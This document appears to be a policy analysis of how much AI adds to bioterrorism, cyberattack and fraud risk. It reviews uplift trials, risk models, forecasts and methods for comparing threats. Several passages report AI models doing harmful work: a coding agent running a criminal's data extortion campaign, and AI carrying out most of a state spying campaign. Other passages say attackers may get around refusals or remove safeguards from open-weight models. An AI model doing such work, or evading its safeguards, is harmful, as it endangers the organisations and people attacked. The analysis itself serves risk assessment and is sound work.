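Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI did better than experts with the internet. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use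 of the models' abilities.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

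So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The pooled analysis was unplanned, but it is probably a better guide than comparing four people with five. The evidence is consistent with a small benefit but not with a fourfold one like that in the computer study.

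One common explanation is **tacit knowledge**, the practical skill people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

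The participants used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for only the last two weeks. Newer models have surpassed these, so the trial doesn't reflect the advice novices can get now. It is uncertain whether better advice would have let more participants finish, because a lack of practical skill may still have stopped them. Repeating the trial with current models would help to answer this.

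### What companies and governments now test

Some of the newest tests measure what a model can do for a scientist. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2. OpenAI's two tests measure whether the model can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments and whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. The third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. These tests give useful early signs of more capable models, but they don't measure how much a novice gains.

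Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of how the tools work, partly to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether general-purpose AI agents can recreate such tools from the published part (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). If the agents can, withholding the rest gives less protection than developers expect.

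Companies often act without estimating the risk. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a "precautionary and provisional" step, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be impossible. Being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason to add a safeguard, but it is much less useful for ranking threats, because a company might be equally unable to rule out a risk of one in a hundred and one in a million.

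### Whose uplift a trial measures

An AI model may greatly improve a novice's chances of success but do little for an expert, or the reverse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* therefore recommends that evaluators describe the attacker they have in mind before they design a test. The description covers six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Money, for instance, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million.

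One example is a radicalised graduate researcher who knows microbiology, works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and is willing to spend months. This person already knows what a quiz would test, so AI would matter mainly as a planning aid. To measure that, evaluators would need to give planning tasks to people with advanced training, because undergraduates would be poor substitutes.

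The laboratory trial tested only one combination of these attributes. Its participants knew little biology and worked alone for eight weeks, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and were given the materials. Few attackers would have so little knowledge and such good facilities. The trial therefore doesn't measure how often novices would succeed if they had to find a laboratory and materials themselves.

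When discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, several of the 12 developers' safety policies surveyed in the taxonomy describe someone with basic technical training, while those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. But the users in five worrying biology cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 were scientists, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. These cases suggest that evaluators should test skilled users as well as novices, though five cases that one company noticed can't show who is most dangerous, and the research may have had a legitimate purpose.

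Researchers can recruit a carefully specified group in large numbers. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people and checked volunteers' degrees, courses and experience with AI. They ended up with 527 teams of non-specialists across the four kinds of weapon. The results of trials on that scale are much less likely than those of the laboratory trial to depend on four or five people.

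The taxonomy leaves out intent, so two researchers with the same training, money and equipment get the same profile even if only one would consider an attack. A profile can therefore improve an estimate of vulnerability (V), but estimating threat (T) requires other information.

### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, who also worked on the laboratory trial, has made one of the few attempts to cover the whole distance. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or groups of up to five who try to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors:

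Expected deaths a year = people with the education and money × share able to make a virus × share who also succeed outside a laboratory trial × share who would try that year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in that epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. This avoids some of the error that comes from multiplying overall averages when the factors are correlated, as they may be here because training can affect both people's ability and their willingness to try.

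The main scenario assumes that, in a controlled trial, a future AI system enables an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. It also assumes that expert judges find the system helps people produce satisfactory attack plans. Without new safeguards, the estimates change as follows, with ranges giving 90% intervals.

| | Baseline | With the AI system |
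|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are reassuringly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had seen the report's numbers and may have stayed near them.

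The mid-2025 models probably did not meet the first test. In the laboratory trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a rough 95% interval from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. An increase of 10 points is outside that range, even though the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza. The trial was shorter than the three months Righetti specifies, and most participants had not graduated, so a longer trial with graduates could give a different result.

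The risk also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. AI that helps only the most patient people would therefore add less risk than AI that helps the others succeed before they give up.

### Forecasts before and after the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by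 April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They estimated the risk in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove nearly all of the increase.

A later survey casts doubt on the link between the virology test and the risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial and about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate of the risk was again 0.3%, although o3 had by then met the condition that the earlier forecasters had said would raise it to 1.5%. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison isn't exact,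 but it suggests that people may say a test result would alarm them and then not change their estimates much when it arrives.

These forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass a demanding virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, while superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. After the forecasters learned the results, the median risk estimate among those who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

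Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, although the success rate was five times as high with AI. That is reasonable because the estimate includes outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents and by attackers who need no help. If AI didn't affect three quarters of the risk, a fivefold rise in the remaining quarter would double the total.

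### What a homeland security reviewer would ask

The National Research Council's criticisms of the BTRA are a good checklist for this newer work, starting with whether the analyst modelled intent or assumed it. Righetti assumed, as a baseline, that about 0.03 in a million people with science or engineering degrees would attempt biological misuse each year. Righetti rates the evidence for this factor as low, though intelligence agencies may have better data.

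The effect of AI on intent is also an assumption. Righetti's description of the model does not list intent among the factors that AI changes, but in the summary table AI doubles the share of people who would try in the two less-trained groups. If intent stays at its baseline, multiplying the table's central values gives about half as much added risk from AI. A reviewer would want separate results for AI making people more able and AI making more people try. The model also doesn't let attackers choose between a virus and a bomb, so it can't show whether better defences would make them switch weapons.

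Righetti's model matches its level of detail to the available data much better than the BTRA did, which needed thousands of probabilities for each agent. It has only six factors, few enough for a critic to change one and see how the result changes, and Righetti provides an online version for doing this. But Righetti rates the evidence as low for three of the six (laboratory success, intent and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic), and a more elaborate model would not fix that.

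History provides only a weak check on these estimates. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but fifty years without an epidemic of this kind rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 6% a year. Both of Righetti's central estimates are far below that. The number of attempts would be easier to check. If the estimated share of people who would try applies to everyone in each group, the baseline implies between two and three attempts a year worldwide, and the AI scenario implies about five.

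Unlike the BTRA, Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute both publish absolute numbers. But Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians of very uncertain estimates. A decision-maker comparing expected losses needs the averages, which a few very bad possibilities pull upwards. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, the averages are about four times as high, at roughly 8,000 and 58,000. An official who compared Righetti's medians with average losses from fraud would rank biology too low.

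### Scarce intent or falling barriers

People who consider the risk low can point to the laboratory trial, in which almost everyone failed despite having AI, equipment and materials. Aum Shinrikyo also failed, although it had far more people and money than a lone attacker would. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to harm and for better-controlled experiments. The computer and laboratory trials have since provided some of that evidence, and the laboratory trial, which was more realistic, found a smaller effect. The case for low risk is stronger still because very few people with the necessary skills seem to want to cause an epidemic.

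The opposing argument is that these barriers are weakening and that a single failure could kill millions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory. Newer models give more accurate advice, which supports this warning. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates several ways AI could help terrorists and warns that its ratings for biological attacks may be too low, because RAND researchers reported in December 2025 that current models increase the risk.

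The laboratory trial is good evidence against large uplift for novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence about skilled users or the models of late 2026. The sceptics' better argument is that few people intend such attacks, but intent would have to be very rare to settle the matter. If people attempted attacks a tenth as often as Righetti assumes, or about once every four years at baseline, AI would still add about 1,200 deaths a year using the median figures. To reach a much lower estimate, a sceptic also has to argue that releases would rarely cause epidemics or that the epidemics would be small.

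The forecasters in the later survey disagreed by far more than a factor of ten. Before they saw the trial results, a quarter of them put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If the outbreak killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central figure, those probabilities would mean 125 and 25,000 expected deaths a year. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, but that doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. Anyone who ranks biological misuse first on this evidence should say which estimate of expected deaths they believe and how much of it they attribute to AI.

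## Estimating what AI adds to cyberattack and fraud

Cyberattacks and frauds happen every day, so analysts can start from real cases, which they can't do for engineered epidemics. But the record is incomplete, because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often stay quiet to protect their reputations. Analysts therefore can't calculate a success rate just by dividing successful attacks by attempted ones, and experts have to estimate the missing figures.

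### How SaferAI builds an estimate

SaferAI, the non-profit that asks experts narrow questions about single steps of an attack, published its cyber models in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe nine models, each covering a different kind of attack, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They chose these attacks by combining types of attacker, target and method. They favoured already common attacks, removed unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

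Each model estimates the annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the dollar damage from a success. This is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, with threat measured as the number of attempts. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 22 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss almost doubles to $39.6 million, although no factor rises by more than half.

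To estimate the success rate, the modellers split an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It has 14 broad steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines, and the modellers include only those whose failure would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before. The baseline data come from police, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed every model.

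The modellers then need to link an AI model's abilities to these numbers. They use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts what attackers could do with an AI that solves a given task and all easier ones. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to answer, and they covered only one scenario, in which ransomware locks a small firm's files until it pays. Each expert still had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

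For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each draw takes all its numbers from a single simulated specialist, so a specialist's pessimism about every factor carries through the whole calculation. That is better than mixing one specialist's view of success rates with another's view of damage.

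### Seven rises and two falls

The table shows how the estimated annual damage changed between the baseline and attackers with full use of the best AI of late 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Change in estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Largest rise |
| Individual professionals | Data theft with bought passwords | Rise |
| Individual professionals | Stealing passwords to sell | Rise |
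| Criminal groups | Flooding websites with traffic | Rise |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware against small firms | Rise |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
| Capable states | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Rise |
| Capable states | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Rise |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Fall |

The team had already dropped the attacks where it expected AI to make little difference, so seven rises out of nine is a weaker result than it would otherwise be. The two falls are more informative, mainly about the method. The simulated experts' answers included the claim that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone can lower an average.

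For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models calculate the average as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 attackers, a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 100, which gives an average of about 24. If a simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range from 6 to 24, the average drops to 13. The model therefore calculates that AI reduces the number of attackers, even though the expert estimated an increase.

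Some outside evidence counts against the fall in espionage. Jackson and colleagues describe an Anthropic investigation, published in November 2025, which found that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. That share doesn't measure any increase in success, but a state group would be unlikely to hand over so much work to a tool that mostly hindered it.

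The simulated and human experts also differed on the scenario that both groups estimated, ransomware against small firms. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. An analyst who used the human figures for this scenario and the simulated figures for all the others might rank it first only because human experts had estimated it.

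Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. For now, the results seem too unreliable even for that. A narrowed range can turn a rise into a fall, and it affects some scenarios more than others, so relative comparisons can be wrong too.

A further weakness of the phishing result, the largest rise in the table, is that neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people. Experts had to infer skill at deception from skill at breaking software. The inference may well be right, since the simulated experts pointed to AI's existing ability to research targets and write personalized emails. But a better score on Cybench would be poor evidence that phishing had become more dangerous.

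AI models are also reaching the benchmarks' maximum scores. SaferAI estimated much higher damage from a "saturated" AI, which reliably solves every task in both benchmarks, than from AI at the level of late 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos has since completed every Cybench task. Any factor that depends on Cybench will now get the same estimate for Mythos as for any later model, however much better that model is.

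### Profits, losses and independence

SaferAI acknowledges that its models treat their main parameters as independent. The models do link the steps within an attack, because each estimate assumes success at the previous step, and a shared benchmark score moves several factors together. But for a given score and expert, the number of attackers in the models doesn't depend on how much money an attack makes, and the success rate doesn't depend on how much the victims have already lost.

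In the invented example, AI raised the loss from $20 million to $39.6 million, but that result changes if profits attract attackers and losses prompt better defences. If the better returns attract 50% more groups, bringing the total to 180, the loss rises to $59.4 million. If firms then improve their defences until only 2% of attempts succeed, it falls back to $39.6 million. At a 1% success rate it is $19.8 million, slightly below the loss before AI. The static model's estimate could therefore be too low or too high, depending on whether attackers or defenders react more strongly.

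SaferAI has considered linking the parameters with copulas, mathematical functions that make separate quantities rise and fall together. Copulas could account for correlation if experts estimated the links well. They wouldn't account for feedback, for the same reason that conditional estimates didn't help DHS with terrorists who react to defences. A copula can represent profitable attacks being more frequent on average, but it can't predict how attackers will respond when banks introduce a new check.

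The team assumed that defences would stay fixed because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) supports this for the near term. Finding flaws and writing deceptive messages can easily be reduced to fewer steps, but defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems that are in use, which is harder to speed up. Over a longer period, according to the report, AI could give defenders an advantage because they can see their own systems and test them continuously. Paul England, a co-author of the report, called the short-term outlook concerning and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic" (Galvin, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). The team's assumption is therefore tolerable for estimating next year's damage but poor for estimating damage in 2031.

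### The damage from a worm

Righetti's bioterrorism model multiplied six factors, and *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) applies a similar approach to worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. It considers only worms that destroy or lock data. Two of these, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. Both relied on attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", which give an attacker deep control of widely used software without the victim having to click on anything.

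Many people would release a worm if they could, as hobbyists regularly did until about 2005, but few can now develop the exploit it needs. In the study's scenario, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. Anyone can download the AI, and it has no safeguards.

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that its members are able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to, which gives pᵢ. Then:

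Chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this probability by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss, and subtracting the baseline gives what AI adds. The formula assumes that the classes act independently, but they may not, since both worms of 2017 used tools from the same leak. This kind of correlation makes the formula's answer too high. For example, if two classes each have a 20% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 36% if they are independent, but only 20% if the same event sets off both.

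Halstead and Righetti count only the first major attack in a year because they didn't think they could model how it would affect later ones. It might frighten firms into improving their security, or it might inspire imitators. Counting only the first attack is an honest way to handle this feedback, but it leaves out part of the harm.

The damage from one attack is hard to estimate too. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code contained a kill switch. Until then, the number of infected machines doubled about every 1.2 hours. Extrapolating that growth for another 13 hours, assuming no machines were protected, gives $3.9 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti consider this far too high, because firms would disconnect their systems, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. They settled on an upper limit of about $150 billion,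 based on scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019.

The study estimates that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. In the 90% intervals behind the estimates, the upper bound is ten to a hundred times the lower bound. The study also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters for overall figures, with 21 respondents in the first wave and 17 in the second.

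| Median answers for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the baseline chance | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups agreed fairly well on how much AI would multiply the risk, but less well on how large the risk is. Members also disagreed, both within and between the groups, about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-tier attackers are, so similar totals can reflect different opinions about which attackers to worry about.

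Halstead and Righetti find the baseline totals implausible, because past worms of this kind have caused only about $1 billion a year on average. The question format may be part of the reason. Respondents had to divide their probability among ranges of damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That 0.1% adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected loss, as much as AI adds in the model. Few people can tell whether they believe 0.1% or 0.01%, but the difference could change where worms rank.

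The median expert forecast that AI would reach this capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029, according to the study's summary (a later chapter puts both a year later). In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded at the same task twice in several hundred tries. None of the attacks that Mythos developed had every feature of an elite exploit, and the people running it were expert teams with large budgets rather than moderately skilled hackers. But Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and can't rule out that a freely available Mythos without safeguards would meet their condition.

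### Phishing and frequent evidence

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, is much better suited to estimation than worms because it is so common. Jackson and colleagues use it to demonstrate a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of linked quantities in which evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks. The phishing study looks at how AI affects the writing of messages, the choice of targets and the volume of campaigns, and covers AI tools that defenders use against phishing. It is meant to break a general worry into quantities that people can measure and keep revising, and it doesn't propose a definitive threshold for unacceptable risk.

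An invented example shows why frequency matters so much here. Suppose analysts think that AI-written messages deceive either 2% or 4% of the people who receive them, and consider both rates equally likely. They follow 1,000 messages and find that 36 people were deceived. That result is about 160 times more likely if the true rate is 4% than if it is 2%, so within a week the analysts could be more than 99% sure that 4% is the right one of the two.

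For worms, by comparison, the median expert's answers imply about a 12% chance of a $10 billion worm in a year without the new AI capability and 41% with it. Someone who thinks it equally likely that attackers do or don't have the capability, and then sees a year without such a worm, should lower the probability that they do from 50% to about 40%. It would take several such years to settle whether attackers have the capability, and by then the AI models would be obsolete.

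Banks have plentiful data on fraudulent payments, but they often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write the message that led to one. A rise in fraud might also come from an economic downturn or a new payment system. To measure AI's contribution, analysts need a comparison. For instance, a company could send its own staff harmless test messages, some written by people and some by AI. This test would measure only how often people respond, while the total loss also depends on how many messages criminals send and how much each victim pays.

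Fraudsters change their methods, so analysts would also have to give last month's messages more weight than last year's. Phishing is only one route to fraud, so a good phishing model is little help with cloned voices or fake investment schemes.

### Checking the models against real attacks

In the paper describing SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues point out that numerical predictions are easier to check than words like "significantly". If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stayed flat, its builders would have to review it. A few incidents can't confirm or refute models this uncertain, but they help show what the models should count.

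Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in a month-long data extortion campaign against 17 organisations in early 2025. The AI searched for ways into their systems, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000.

When a criminal uses AI to attack several organisations, analysts can't assume that AI caused all the harm. They need to know what the criminal would have achieved without it. For example, if AI raised the chance of success against each organisation from 40% to 60%, it would account for a third of the expected loss. If the criminal couldn't have attempted the attacks without AI, it would account for all of the loss.

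AI can also do harm without a successful attack, by leaving defenders less time once a flaw becomes public. In a 2026 test that Halstead and Righetti report, Claude Mythos produced demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws. It produced the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

Suppose that, after such a disclosure, many websites shut for a day because their owners fear an attack before they can install the patch. SaferAI's models count damage per successful attack and the worm study counts damage from worms, so neither would include the cost of the shutdowns. A ranking that counts only successful attacks will understate cyber risk if such shutdowns become common.

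The AI tools that companies install also add risk. The National Academies warn that AI agents and systems connected to an organisation's data give attackers new openings. SaferAI and GovAI both estimate how much attackers gain from using AI themselves, which benchmarks can help measure. The risk from companies' own AI tools depends on how many companies install them and what the tools have permission to do, so a firm could increase its risk without any AI model becoming more capable.

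The National Academies also found no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems attack or defend, or to track how those abilities change. Even an excellent benchmark for attackers would not measure how fast websites install security fixes.

### How long restricted access helps

SaferAI assumes in its risk models that attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI, but in practice developers restrict access. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations so that they could strengthen their defences. Such controls are much less useful once a comparable open-weight model is released, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

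The National Academies think that limits on access to AI models may give defenders more time, but are unlikely to last as open-weight models spread around the world. How much time defenders gain depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones.

Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of widely used software install 90% of repairs within two weeks to three months of release. If the lag is six months and installation takes the full three, defenders with early access would have about three months to find the flaws and write the repairs. Several of the study's respondents doubted that even a four-month head start would be enough, because defenders have so much software to protect. The lag is also only an upper limit on how long the protection lasts. Respondents expected refusals and similar safeguards to hold back mainly less skilled attackers, while sophisticated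 groups might get around them or steal the model itself.

Access controls can keep many attackers from using the best AI for as long as open-weight models trail it, and this delay begins again with each new restricted model. A risk estimate that assumes unrestricted access is therefore too pessimistic when a closed model first appears and becomes more realistic each month. An analyst comparing cyberattack with other threats should date the estimate and say which models attackers are likely to have by that date.

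## Comparing unlike threats and choosing countermeasures

Even good estimates for each kind of AI misuse would be hard to compare. Righetti estimated the risk of biological attack in deaths, SaferAI estimated the risk of cyberattack in dollars, and the harm from a covert influence campaign has no obvious unit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) pointed out that DHS's bioterrorism assessment didn't help compare unlike threats either.

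A company doesn't always need to rank a rare biological catastrophe, everyday fraud and influence operations on one list. Its biologists can't do the work of its fraud specialists, so each team can rank the threats in its own field. But whoever divides the budget between the teams is comparing those threats, with or without a written method, because money spent on one isn't available for another.

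### Units, weights and bad years

The simplest way to compare unlike threats is to measure them in one unit, such as a person's yearly chance of being killed. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, who found that regulators in several developed countries roughly agree on which risks are acceptable. They consider a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million or 2 million acceptable. Terrorism outside war zones generally falls in the acceptable range.

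Righetti's bioterrorism model implies that the future AI system would raise a person's average yearly risk of death from about 1 in a million, at the edge of the acceptable range, to 1 in 140,000, almost in the unacceptable range. Fraud would look negligible on this scale however much money people lost to it, because it kills few people directly.

Measuring harm in money lets analysts include fraud, but they then have to put a dollar value on a death. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) give a common US figure of $6 million to $7 million and describe a study for DHS that recommended doubling it for deaths from terrorism. Suppose biological attack causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and fraud costs $10 billion. At $6.5 million a death, the deaths count as $6.5 billion and fraud ranks first. At $13 million, they count as $13 billion and biological attack ranks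 first. The ranking depends on whether a death from terrorism is worse than another death, which analysts can't determine from data about attacks.

A scale can also put a dollar value on a death by accident. In the study of 272 AI experts, the catastrophic level began at either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Treating those thresholds as equally bad would value a death at only $100,000.

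A **multi-attribute value model** is a weighted index, like DHS's grant formula, but its scores measure different kinds of harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *A value model for evaluating homeland security decisions* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2011) presents a model of this general type. It lists objectives, gives a way to measure each, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. The paper also uses the model to develop a severity index for terrorist attacks. In *Countering Terrorism*, Keeney explains that decisions like these are about how much of each value to give up, not which value to choose.

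People can interpret the weights only if they know the range of each scale. Suppose deaths run from 0 to 1,000, financial losses run from 0 to $10 billion, and both scales have the same weight. One death then counts as much as a $10 million loss. If an analyst extends the death scale to a million to cover epidemics but doesn't change the weights, one death counts as much as a $10,000 loss.

People's scores may also reflect which options they already favor. When students and police officers scored six options for domestic intelligence, supporters of an option rated it higher on every attribute than people who found it unacceptable.

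Another choice is which years to look at. Suppose biology has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $2 trillion epidemic, worms have a 10% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and fraud costs $3 billion every year. The table shows the losses in billions of dollars.

| Measure of loss | Biology | Worms | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Typical (median) year | 0 | 0 | 3 |
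| Loss in a one-in-20 bad year (95th percentile) | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | 1,000 | 50 | 3 |

Fraud ranks first in a typical year, worms in a one-in-20 bad year (the 95th percentile), and biology on the other two measures. The 95th percentile doesn't reflect the epidemic, which happens in fewer than one year in 20. Measures that concentrate on the worst outcomes are called **tail measures**, and someone has to decide how far into the tail to look. An official who ranks threats by the worst 1% of years is willing to accept more ordinary harm to avoid a disaster.

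Banks and insurers use tail measures because a bad enough year can put them out of business. Their usual measure is economic capital, roughly the money a firm needs to keep operating after a worst-case outcome. The National Research Council found no single measure that could serve the same purpose for DHS.

### Separate columns for separate harms

A 2009 working paper from the DHS risk office concluded, from an informal poll of risk analysts who had volunteered to answer, that terrorism could be compared with natural hazards. The National Research Council replied in 2010 that the analysts' answers showed a subject still being researched rather than an established method. It advised DHS that the two kinds of risk "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk".

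The committee recommended comparative analysis, which sets risks side by side in whatever units suit them, rather than integrated analysis, which converts every risk to the same unit. Under this approach, DHS would find options that were adequate for the various people affected, and its leaders would use their judgement to choose among them.

This is sensible given how much better the evidence on floods is, but leaders still trade lives against money when they choose between options. If they don't write down the trade-off, they may pay $2 million to prevent a death in one programme and refuse to pay $1 million in another. They could keep the harms in separate columns and also calculate the ranking under several stated weights to see whether the order changes.

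DHS kept different kinds of harm separate in its next national comparison. Its public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists 23 kinds of event, of which nine are natural, four accidental and ten deliberate. For each, the analysts estimated how often it would happen and how much harm it would do in six categories: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic cost, displacement from homes, psychological distress and environmental damage. They gave low, high and best estimates, put no dollar value on deaths, and did not try to calculate an overall score. They compared events only to within a factor of about ten and reported only differences that remained significant despite the uncertainty.

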